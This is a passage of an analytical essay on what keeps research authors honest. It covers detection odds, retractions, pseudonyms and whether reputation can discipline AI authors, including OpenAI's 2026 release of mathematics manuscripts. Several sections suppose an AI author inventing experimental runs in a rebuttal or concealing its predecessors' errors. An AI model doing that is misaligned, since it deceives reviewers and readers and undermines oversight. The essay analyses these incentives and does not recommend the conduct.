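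The result fits the idea that the risk of detection deters people, but researchers may also expect less detection because they have already slipped invented data past reviewers. Expecting reviewers to detect misconduct had no connection with lesser offences, such as playing down a study's flaws. Researchers who subscribed more strongly to scientific norms also admitted less misconduct, with odds 21% lower per standard deviation, so conscience may prevent some of it.

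### The odds of a retraction

Journals have retracted about 0.12% of the papers published in 2021, according to *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026). The rate has doubled roughly every five and a half years since 1992, and the median delay between publication and retraction was about two years over the last decade of the data. Retractions for misconduct seem to take longer than retractions for error. Among 2,047 retracted biomedical papers, the average delay was 47 months for misconduct and 26 months for error, according to *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013).

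Retraction rates and delays vary enormously between publishers. Oppenlaender counted 46,087 retractions at ten of them. Elsevier had retracted about 4 papers in every 10,000 and Hindawi 320, and the median delay ranged from 41 days at IEEE to more than four years at PLoS. Many of these retractions were part of mass clean-ups. At Hindawi, 90% of the notices mention a third party's involvement, which is consistent with paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers. Those cases differ from that of an author who has quietly invented one set of runs. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences, has retracted 354 papers, none of them for misconduct or plagiarism. All but seven of the retractions date from a single quarter of 2021, when ACM retracted two whole proceedings over compromised peer review. ACM calls its threshold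 for retraction "extremely high". It also keeps a private archive of papers it has removed, so the public record may be incomplete.

Far more researchers admit misconduct than ever face a retraction. In the Dutch survey, 4.3% admitted fabrication, 4.2% falsification and 8.3% at least one of the two, all within three years. The survey added chance to each answer so that no single reply could incriminate anyone. Earlier surveys produced lower figures. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled several of them and found that about 2% of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. Admissions also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Prevalence and factors associated with research misconduct among faculty*, a survey of about 70 academics in Uganda, only one admitted having "ever falsified data", but seven said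 they had changed data before or after analysing it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the chance of detection. If 1,000 researchers who behave like the Dutch respondents each write two papers a year, they will publish 6,000 papers in three years, and journals will retract about seven. About a third of the retractions in Steen and colleagues' sample were for fabrication or falsification, which makes two or three of the seven. But 83 of the researchers would admit to one or the other. If each of them did it in one paper, the chance that such a paper is retracted for it is about 3%.

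The exact number is unreliable. Two papers a year is a guess, only about a fifth of the researchers invited at the participating universities completed the survey, and some admissions may concern work that was never published. But the estimate would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Suppose again that a lie gains an author 10 and that other people's trust is worth 2 a year. Even a very patient author, with δ = 0.99, would need a detection probability of 5% to stay honest. For an author with δ = 0.95, a 3% risk of detection means an expected loss of about 1.1, and trust would have to be worth more than 17 a year to deter the lie.

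A retraction's delay matters much less than its rarity. If the loss begins four years after the lie instead of one, the author's continuation value at a yearly discount factor of 0.95 falls only from 38 to about 33.

So the threat of retraction can hardly be what keeps most authors honest if they know how unlikely it is. But they may overestimate the risk, and then it can still deter them. The Dutch respondents rated the likelihood that reviewers would detect bad practice at 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Authors may also fear consequences that a retraction database doesn't record, such as a colleague who tries the method, can't get it to work and tells others.

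### When the false statement is in the rebuttal

A retraction applies to a paper, not to its rebuttal. If the flood paper's author puts the invented runs into the final text, a journal that finds out can retract the paper for false data. If the runs appear only in the rebuttal, every sentence of the published paper may be true, and the grounds for retraction would have to be how the paper came to be accepted. Retractions on those grounds are hard to find. Many retractions do cite compromised peer review, but this usually means that someone manipulated the choice of reviewers or the reviews themselves, rather than that an author misled genuine reviewers.

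If a journal rejects a paper, there is nothing to retract. The Embassy of Good Science's *Data fabrication in a rejected manuscript* gives a journal's account of two submissions with clearly fabricated data. The journal examined the original patient files, and the lead author admitted that the team had recruited only a few patients and made up the rest, but blamed the co-authors. The journal reported the matter to the author's institution, which cleared the author of misconduct. The author then published one of the manuscripts elsewhere. The journal detected the fabrication about as well as anyone ever does during review, and the author still seems to have lost little more than time.

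### Authors who report their own errors

Readers seem to have kept trusting authors who reported their own errors, and this may be the most useful of Lu and colleagues' findings for rebuttals. In 312 of the 1,423 retractions in their database, the authors had reported the problem to the journal. The retracted papers themselves lost more than 80% of their citations, whoever had reported the problem.

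Suppose an author finds a serious error in the flood paper while preparing the rebuttal. Conceding it means losing the 10 that acceptance would bring. If the detection probability is 0.3 and the continuation value is 38, hiding the error carries an expected loss of 11.4, so the author does better to concede. But if reviewers also thought a little less of authors who admit errors, and the author lost another 2 as a result, conceding would lose 12 and the author would hide the error. If the community treated authors who confess as harshly as those who are exposed, conceding would lose 48, and no author who cared only about the consequences would confess, even if exposure were certain.

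Lu and colleagues suggest that the finding may instead reflect more innocent errors among authors who report their own. A contaminated sample can ruin a paper as completely as fraud can, but it is weak evidence about the author's honesty. *Costly Collaborations* (Mongeon and Larivière, 2014) offers some support for this explanation. After a retraction for error, co-authors did no worse than a comparison group, and those in the middle of the author list did slightly better, whereas fraud cases looked clearly different. But Azoulay and colleagues found that authors lost 8.2% of their citations over honest mistakes, so innocence alone does not seem to protect an author. The studies' samples differ too much to settle the question.

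It is also unclear what counts as self-reporting. Authors reported the problem in 22% of Lu and colleagues' cases, but Memon and colleagues classed 48% of the retraction notices they read by hand as author-led. Some authors may have come forward only after a reader had started asking questions. A better study would take errors of the same kind and seriousness and compare those that authors reported before anyone else noticed with those that outsiders found.

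An author who concedes an honest mistake can expect to keep readers' trust, whether readers are rewarding the confession or forgiving the mistake. Most errors that come up in a rebuttal are probably honest, and conceding them before publication should harm the author less than a retraction, since nobody has yet built on the result. But if readers keep their trust because the mistake was innocent, and not because the author confessed, an author who confesses to fabricating runs should not expect the same treatment.

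An author who could lie, confess only if a reviewer asked for the computer's records, and still keep everyone's trust would risk very little by lying. The exemption is therefore safest when it covers only errors that authors report before anyone questions them. The same limit would be safest for a developer that trains an AI author to confess.

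## Names, lasting identity and authors that can be replaced

An author loses citations and job offers after a retraction only because people can tell which other papers and applications come from the same person. A sentence about ten random starts can affect its writer years later because the writer's name is attached to it. At the large machine learning conferences, however, authors write their rebuttals anonymously, and the conference's rules determine whether readers ever learn who wrote them.

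### When the name comes out

ICLR publishes authors' names after the decisions, even for rejected papers, and authors can't avoid this by withdrawing a paper once they have seen its reviews. Under ICLR's 2027 guidelines, a withdrawn paper stays public, its authors' names appear immediately, and nobody can delete it. Since ICLR accepts only about 30% of submissions, the policy matters for most of them.

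The policy is old, but ICLR's organisers consider it especially valuable now that AI systems can produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot verify the claims in them. They think authors who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to put their names to it whatever the outcome.

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) leaves most unsuccessful authors unnamed. NeurIPS (2026) publishes the reviews and discussions of accepted papers. Authors whose paper is rejected have two weeks to opt in to making it public under their names, and few seem to do so. The 2025 conference received 21,575 submissions, but Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 5,275 accepted papers and only 251 rejected ones, less than 2% of those the conference did not accept.

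Suppose the flood paper's author invents the ten runs and NeurIPS rejects the paper anyway. Only the reviewers and organisers will have read the false sentence, and the reviewers don't know who wrote it. The author can then submit the paper elsewhere. The next reviewers are unlikely to see the old rebuttal if they follow a rule like NeurIPS's, which tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews because they might reveal the authors. Even at ICLR, an author can send a comment to the area chair alone, and a false statement there may never become public.

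In anonymous review, reviewers can't consider an author's record because they don't know whose paper they are reading, but concern for that record can still keep the author honest if their name will come out later. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that accountability online usually fails because people can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous. ICLR authors are anonymous for a few months, but they can't discard their names.

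### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick modeled what happens when people can change their names freely. In the model, members of a community meet in random pairs each round. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done. After every round, some members leave for good and newcomers take their places.

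If nobody can change names, members of a community can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But a cheat who can freely take a new name can escape this punishment, because they look exactly like an honest newcomer. Members could instead respond to any offence by all cheating each other from then on, but then a single mistake or one malicious member would end cooperation for everyone.

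A more robust solution is for established members to sometimes cheat newcomers in their first round. Newcomers accept this because they will be trusted members afterwards. A cheat who takes a new name is treated as a newcomer again, so changing names is no longer worthwhile.

The dues also fall on honest newcomers. If a share *s* of the members leaves each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − *s*/(2 − *s*), or about 0.95 when a tenth leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does substantially better. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable as long as names are easy to replace.

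ICLR's 2027 rules limit each author to one submission on which none of the authors has previously published at a major machine learning venue. The organisers wanted to save reviewers' time, not to stop people from changing names, but the rule also makes a new name less useful than an established one. The organisers worry that it will tempt established researchers to lend their names to papers they did not work on.

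Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives to dues. One is an entry fee, but a fee large enough to deter rich cheats would keep poorer honest people out. The other is to give each person a single pseudonym that they can never replace. An intermediary would check applicants' identities, but encryption would keep it from knowing which pseudonym each received. Ford and Strauss would hand out such pseudonyms at in-person gatherings. Both pseudonym schemes work by counting people, and it is hard to see how they could count AI authors, which have no bodies and which an operator can copy at will.

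### What it costs to start again

In the honesty condition, lying doesn't pay if the gain *g* is at most the detection probability *q* times the continuation value, *L*. Now suppose that an exposed author can start again under a new name. Let *k* be the reset cost, which includes any fee and the present value of what the author loses while people still distrust the newcomer. The author will start again whenever that is cheaper than living with the damaged name, so exposure can never cost more than *k*. Honesty then pays if

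*g* ≤ *q* · min(*L*, *k*).

The author in the earlier example gains 10 from lying, has a continuation value of 38 and faces a detection probability of 0.3. The expected loss from lying is 11.4, so the author stays honest. If the author can start again at a loss of only 20, the expected loss falls to 6 and the author lies. A good name is still worth 38, but only 20 of that is at risk. The loss from starting again would have to be at least about 33 to keep the author honest, and if it were below 10, even certain detection would not be enough.

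If distrust of newcomers were the only penalty for starting over under a new name, it would have to last 41 years to keep this author honest, given δ = 0.95 and trust worth 2 a year. No research field could distrust its students for that long.

Most human researchers don't need such a long probation to deter them. Someone who changed names to escape a bad record would also have to give up their degree, publications and references. An operator loses almost nothing by renaming an AI author, so *k* is close to zero unless reviewers distrust unfamiliar systems.

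### When a better record makes cheating more tempting

Someone with a good record has more to lose by cheating but also more to gain, and Gatta and colleagues work out which effect is stronger. In their model, an AI agent's record has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence the ratings rest on). An excellent rating from three customers attracts less work than the same rating from three thousand. In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee or betrays its customers by keeping part of what they entrusted to it. A betrayal damages or wipes out the agent's record, and the agent may also have to pay a reset cost.

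In their main simulations, the agent's fee is 6% of the value of the work, and it can take 70% by betraying its customers. Suppose a better record brings in another 100 of work each period. The agent can then gain 70 more once by betraying its customers, or 6 more every period by staying honest. With a discount factor of 0.9, 6 in this and every later period is worth 60 today, which is less than 70, so the better record makes betrayal more tempting. With a discount factor of 0.95 it is worth 120, so the better record makes the agent more careful. This calculation holds when ratings change slowly and becomes less accurate as they respond faster to recent work.

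If the agent must put down a deposit worth 20% of the work and forfeits it for cheating, the extra 100 of work adds only 50 to what it can gain from betrayal. If tying up money costs 3% a period, the extra honest income falls from 6 to 5.4, which is worth 54 at a discount factor of 0.9. Because 54 is more than 50, a better record no longer makes betrayal more tempting, but the deposit costs an honest agent a tenth of its fee.

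In the model, a larger deposit also doesn't make honest agents work harder, and may make them work less, because extra business is worth less to them. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can even increase the temptation to cheat for agents with the best records. In the slow-moving case, though, it never makes an honest agent start cheating.

In the simulations, agents that have to start from nothing after a betrayal generally have less reason to cheat than agents that keep their old name and part of their record. Most researchers who have had a paper retracted resemble the second group, since they keep their names and lose only a modest share of their citations.

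Authors whom reviewers have stopped checking face the same temptation, but the model overstates the chance of detection. In it, a betrayal always damages the agent's record, whereas, judging by the retraction figures, an author who fabricates results has only about a 3% chance of a retraction for it.

A low chance of detection also makes deposits impractical. If an exposed author also forfeits a deposit *D*, lying brings no net gain on average when *g* ≤ *q* · (min(*L*, *k*) + *D*). With a gain of 10 and a reset cost of 20, a deposit of 14 is enough at a detection probability of 0.3. At 3%, it would have to be about 313. If a conference held that sum for two years and tying up money cost 3% a year, an honest author would lose about 19, nearly twice the gain from lying. Deposits are practical only if audits make detection much more likely. Somebody also has to rule on who has cheated, and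 an honest author whose result fails to replicate could wrongly lose the deposit.

### Who the AI author is

The risk of losing a reputation or deposit keeps an author honest only if whoever would bear the loss also decides what the rebuttal contains. A human author fills both roles, but for an AI author there are several candidates, and none clearly fills both.

| Possible holder of the reputation | Does it last? | Can it lose anything it values? | Does it choose the words? |
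|---|---|---|---|
| A single conversation | Usually only as long as the exchange | Little or nothing after the exchange ends | Yes |
| A model version | Until the operator retires it | Unclear | Yes, through all its copies |
| A model family | Often for years | The value of the name belongs to the operator | Only through its current version |
| The operator | Often for years | Yes, money and standing | Usually only indirectly |

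The single conversation produces the sentence about the ten runs, but it will probably be over long before anyone tries to repeat the experiment. Its memory also usually comes from outside the conversation. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes how one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can serve many conversations at once. The surrounding software makes them look like one continuous speaker by supplying saved logs, instructions and profile data. A reviewer who writes back after a week may get an answer from a new run of the model that has only a transcript of the old one.

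This continuity can also break without the other party noticing. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) tested AI agents playing an assigned persona, a character with its own name and manner. When the software stopped supplying the persona's instructions, some agents kept giving replies that seemed appropriate but identified themselves as the underlying model when asked. The study covers only one model family and one software set-up, but it suggests that a run of sensible replies under one name is weak evidence that the same persona wrote them all.

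A model version lasts longer, and its copies share their weights, so a tendency to invent results in one rebuttal will probably show up in others. That makes the habit easier to expose than a person's single lie. If copies of a version tell the same kind of lie in 100 rebuttals, and each lie independently has a 3% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 95%. But exposure may come too late. If it takes two years and the operator replaces the version after one, the version is in the retiring author's position from its first rebuttal.

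It is also unclear what a version could lose. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but this threat affects its answers only if the version has aims that retraining would frustrate and considers the threat when it writes.

The family name stays the same when one model replaces another, but it can mislead readers about the model that now carries it. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled people sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a name less informative about its holder, though still somewhat informative. An operator that puts a familiar product name on a newly trained model does something similar. The new model may be better or worse than the old one, but customers will initially trust it about as much.

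The operator is the only candidate that clearly lasts and has something to lose. It influences what its AI writes through training, instructions and checks, but it may release thousands of rebuttals without reading them. Its AI's lies harm it only if people blame it for them.

Developers may be able to influence what an AI treats as itself. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI can coherently identify with its instance (the single conversation), its model or its persona. According to a *Literature Review* of that work, changing what models identified with altered their tendency to take harmful actions as much as changing their explicit goals did. A developer might therefore train an AI author to treat the reputation of later versions as its own. This would give the AI a longer future to care about, but also a reason to conceal its predecessors' errors.

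### Giving the AI something to lose

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a legal and philosophical paper, distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting unit with coherent goals of its own. Thin identity is enough for suing an operator, but deterring the AI itself requires thick identity, because an AI has no reason to stop misbehaving if the penalty falls on a different AI. The argument requires only that AIs pursue goals a penalty can obstruct, not that they are conscious.

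Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, and every official action would need its digital certificate. The AIs in charge would need those resources for their own goals, so they would have reason to share control only with AIs with the same goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave as lasting agents with something to lose.

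*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a related proposal, under which some AI agents would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. It names the proposal after the *peculium*, a separate fund in Roman law that capped its owner's liability.

An A-corp that published research could forfeit computing power whenever an audit found a false statement in one of its rebuttals. Unlike a single conversation, it would still exist at the time of the audit, and unlike a typical operator, it would be run by AIs. But selecting for well-run A-corps would take time, and nobody knows whether AIs would come to value a company's resources as the proposal requires. If the human owners could easily close one A-corp and open another, they could also leave the bad record behind, so the register of owners would have to link the two.

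### Identifiers for AI authors

Any of these arrangements requires someone to establish which AI made the statement. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a version tag, or a hash of the model's weights (a short code computed from them), as only a partial identifier, because every copy of a release shares it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifiers for single instances, such as one chat session, along with information that others can check before dealing with the system. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer.

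An AI author may consist of several agents. Suppose one of them trained the flood model four times but reported ten runs to a second agent, which wrote the rebuttal. Penalising the second agent for lying would miss the source of the false number. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an identifier could link the activities of sub-agents to the agent that started them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every agent's actions and the messages agents send each other, under identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical copies. With such a log, an investigator could find which agent first reported ten runs instead of four.

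Identifiers need not conflict with anonymous review. A conference could keep an AI author's identifier sealed until decisions are made, as ICLR does with human names. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether identifier schemes would be effective or practical at scale, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that people could steal identifiers.

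An identifier can also be permanent without being tied to anyone. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a proposed standard that gives an AI agent a permanent entry on the Ethereum blockchain and lets customers rate the agent publicly. The entry doesn't have to name an accountable person or company, and whoever runs the agent can abandon the entry and register another.

### An error record for each version

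An AI version's error record can help reviewers even if it disciplines nobody, and it could become informative much faster than a person's. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen statements the version has made about experiments and find none of them false, reviewers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its similar statements are false. Few human authors will make 300 such statements in rebuttals over a career, but a widely used AI author might make that many in a day.

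The record applies only to the system the auditors tested. A hash of the weights would show whether the operator had changed them, but not whether it had changed the instructions or the surrounding software, so the record should include those too. When a new version comes out, reviewers could estimate its error rate from the same operator's earlier versions, then revise the estimate as auditors check the new one. An operator then couldn't escape a bad record by releasing a new version, and a careful operator's new version would start with more trust than one from an unknown operator.

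When new identities are easy to create, operators can distort even this record. If 1% of a version's statements are false, auditors who sample 300 of them have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. An operator that had twenty such versions audited could expect about one to get a clean record by luck, and could advertise only that one. Reviewers need to know how many other versions the operator submitted to interpret a clean record, so the operator should have to register each version before its audit begins.

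## Who answers to the research community for an AI author's work

An author's record is public, but researchers also judge one another in private. The people who review the flood paper may later assess its author's grant application, sit on a hiring committee or choose speakers for a workshop. If they think the author is careless, they can choose someone else without needing proof or a retraction. Private trust can also help an author. A mathematician who finds a gap in a respected colleague's proof will often write to ask about it before telling anyone else.

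An AI author has no use for an invitation to speak, and as far as anyone knows it loses nothing when mathematicians stop reading its papers. But its operator needs researchers, because AI companies hire them, ask them to check results and want them as customers. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, mentions a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. An operator could therefore have something to lose in its AI's place, if a false statement by the AI really did reduce researchers' goodwill towards the operator.

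### Why an AI cannot be an author

Journals require somebody to answer for a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions for authorship, and an author must meet all of them:

- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work;
- draft it or review its intellectual content;
- approve the final version;
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and so make sure that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

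The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, rules out AI authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". Large publishers such as Springer and Wiley take the same view and expect the human authors to check whatever an AI wrote.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that an AI cannot answer for a paper but argues that many human authors can't either. In a multi-hospital medical trial, the statistician may not understand the clinical work, and the doctors may be unable to check the statistics. Some scientific models have developed over so many years that nobody can now reconstruct how they reached their current form. Medical journals, including some that belong to ICMJE, credit many authors who don't meet ICMJE's standard. Researchers already ask AI systems to object to their arguments, write rebuttals, and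 then rebut those rebuttals. A person who did that work would earn co-authorship at some reputable journals.

Levy sees three options. Journals could drop the accountability requirement, in which case some AI systems should already be authors. They could enforce it strictly, but then many important papers would have no authors. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution, which would keep most human authors and still exclude AI. The third is the best reply to the objection. Under it, whoever trained the model in the flood paper would answer for the ten runs, and a co-author who only proved the theorem would not. But if an AI trained the model, nobody would answer for the runs unless one of the humans agreed to.

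Levy also considers a weaker reading of ICMJE's fourth condition, on which an author only has to be able to set up procedures for checking the work, but rejects it as too easy because a coordinator who took no part in the research could meet it. The weaker reading does, however, describe fairly well what an operator can do. When mathematicians complained about the results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, which were far fewer than the company had two months later, a spokesperson replied, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

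### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model in a public online repository. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they covered 372 of the about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%, according to OpenAI's figures in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) adds that almost all the results came from a single AI agent given a single prompt.

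The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI left a notice on each explaining the gap. The article also reports that the company revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying what each result assumed and depended on, and replacing an obsolete citation.

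It is unclear who found the sign error. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), which the Chinese financial news site labels as AI-generated, reports a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair. If its own staff found the error, OpenAI deserves the credit given to authors who report their own mistakes and keep their readers' trust. It deserves less if it benefited from an outsider's unpaid checking. Either way, readers learned of the error within a day, whereas journals typically take about two years to retract a paper.

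Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals, about 42%, had main results that a computer had checked. In November the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, put the share at about 45%. Because the proof checker Lean has checked these proofs, readers only have to compare the formal statements with the original problems, which can be quick. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of one of the most celebrated results, about the zeta function that governs the spacing of prime numbers, is nine lines long and leaves little room for trickery.

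The remaining manuscripts need human readers, and the results often depend on one another. The model's 62-page answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about which equations have solutions in fractions, uses two other new results from the same release. If either failed, the answer would be unproven. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he was not surprised that one error had brought down three manuscripts, and he expected people to find more.

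### How mathematicians reacted

The results impressed even mathematicians who disliked how OpenAI had released them. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said one proof would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics.

Many of the complaints were about who would have to check the manuscripts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short signed comments, Henry Wilton says the quality of the write-ups seems to vary wildly and expects the checking to take months. He also objects that OpenAI named no authors, submitted nothing to journals and withheld basic facts about how it chose the problems and how often the model failed. ICMJE's and COPE's rules didn't apply, because they cover journals and OpenAI had published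 the manuscripts itself. A reader who gets stuck on an ordinary paper can write to its author, whereas readers of these manuscripts could write to the company but hadn't been told which person, if any, understood the passage.

According to 金融界, a campaign group of professional mathematicians issued a statement on 7 October urging colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. If many did, the company would lose reviewers and potential employees, a penalty much like the one a research community can impose on a person. But the group's complaint was that nobody had asked for the work and that releasing over 700 documents at once was a show of power. It would presumably have objected just as strongly if every proof had been correct, so the penalty would give OpenAI no extra reason to make its work accurate.

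### What three withdrawals cost an operator

No individual seems to have lost much when OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts. They had no named authors, and no journal had accepted them. Each result had taken about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000, so replacing all three would cost at most a few thousand dollars. A mathematician whose three papers failed could lose several years' work. People who had already started reading the manuscripts lost some time, and OpenAI did not have to compensate them.

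A single error also damages an operator's reputation less than a person's. Suppose a careful author makes a serious error in one paper out of 200, a careless author makes one in every 20, and readers start out 90% sure that an author is careful. A mathematician then publishes ten papers and has to withdraw one. A careless author is between six and seven times as likely as a careful one to have that record, so readers' confidence that the mathematician is careful should fall to about 58%.

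An operator publishes 722 papers and withdraws three. A careful operator would make three or four errors and a careless one about 36, so readers should be almost certain that this operator is careful. The same reasoning that makes one withdrawal damaging for the mathematician makes three look like a good record for the operator.

This conclusion would be much too generous to OpenAI after one day, because mathematicians had hardly begun to read. But it would take many more errors to change it. A fourth withdrawal would raise the rate from 0.42% to 0.55%, a difference few readers would notice.

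An operator therefore has little reason to worry about one sentence in one rebuttal. It has more reason to worry about its AI's overall error rate, because customers and journalists may notice that, and because one improvement to the model or to the operator's internal checks can prevent many errors. OpenAI might never hear about it if its model invented experimental runs in one rebuttal, but the company would have a serious problem if someone showed that the model did so in one rebuttal out of twenty. So an operator is a useful guarantor mainly when outsiders can measure how often its AI is wrong.

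### When company staff made the claim themselves

A year before the release, one social media post seems to have embarrassed OpenAI more than the three withdrawals later did. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at the company, announced that its GPT-5 model had solved ten open Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and had made progress on eleven others. Ha (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math* that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, publicly corrected Weil and called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Ha also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing and that Yann LeCun of Meta made fun of it.

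Bloom's website listed a problem as open when Bloom did not know of a solution, even if one had been published. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this and deleted or revised their posts, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

Weil's case had nearly all the conditions that let reputation keep people honest. He made a clear public claim under his own name, an expert could check it against the literature, and competitors were happy to spread the correction. None of this is true of an anonymous sentence about ten random starts. It also matters that the false claim was a person's statement about an AI, because Weil could be embarrassed by it and could decide what to post next time.

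The company seems to have taken more care over its next big result. In May 2026 its model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI privately asked Daniel Litt, Will Sawin, Timothy Gowers and several other mathematicians to verify the proof. The company was in effect relying on their reputations to convince readers, who had no reason to trust an unreleased model. Even so, a mathematician quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* pointed out that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas.

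There was similar trouble in August, when OpenAI announced ten results on problems that it said had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American reported that mathematicians found that a key step in one of them combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that another proof relied on an argument from a 2016 paper that Miller co-wrote and presented it as new, which Miller called research misconduct. OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

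So the company may have become more careful about whether a proof was right without becoming equally careful about whether it was new. It is hard to tell from a few releases whether the embarrassment of 2025 had any effect. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper, and blamed the exaggeration on its publicity. This suggests why an operator may respond unevenly. A company's mathematicians care what other mathematicians think of them, while the people who write its announcements may care more about other audiences, and both groups affect its reputation.

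### A withdrawal arranged in advance

AI-written papers have also gone through ordinary peer review. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and colleagues built the AI Scientist, a system that chooses a research question, runs the experiments and writes the paper. They submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted about 70% of submissions, and reviewers accepted one. The team had the organisers' permission and withdrew all three after the review, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. Clune described the AI's papers as "okay but not great", and their faults included references to nonexistent papers.

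This withdrawal was planned, so it penalised nobody. The plan also removed most of the usual reason to mislead reviewers. A student who invents a reference gains a publication if the paper is accepted, but Clune's team could not keep the acceptance, although it did gain publicity. The experiment shows that an AI-written paper could pass review at a fairly undemanding workshop, but not how a team would behave if it could keep the publication.

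People took on more of an author's duties for another system, Zochi. Its developer, Intology, said that one of Zochi's papers had passed review for the main proceedings of a leading language-technology conference. Humans verified the results before submission and communicated with the reviewers. If an AI author's operator did this routinely, a person would at least have read each reply before it went out.

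A conference can ask for such a person but cannot easily tell whether one exists. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, said the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers and requires authors to disclose how they used AI. Sui admitted that journals and conferences usually have no reliable way to detect AI-written material. An author willing to invent ten runs would presumably also hide the AI's role.

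### Making authors explain their papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried a different approach for 2027. It lets authors and reviewers use AI but asks more of the people named as authors. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the experimental rules, nobody may submit more than five papers, all submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

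Public submissions work like ICLR's policy of publishing authors' names on rejected papers, except that the names are visible from the start. The limit of five submissions makes each one more valuable to its author, because a doubtful paper uses up a place. It also stops a few people from signing for a huge number of papers. If OpenAI had been required to name a human author for each of its 722 manuscripts and nobody could sign more than five, it would have needed at least 145 people willing to explain them.

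Submissions to the conference have about doubled despite the limit. The two previous editions drew about 800 each, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. There might have been more without the new rules.

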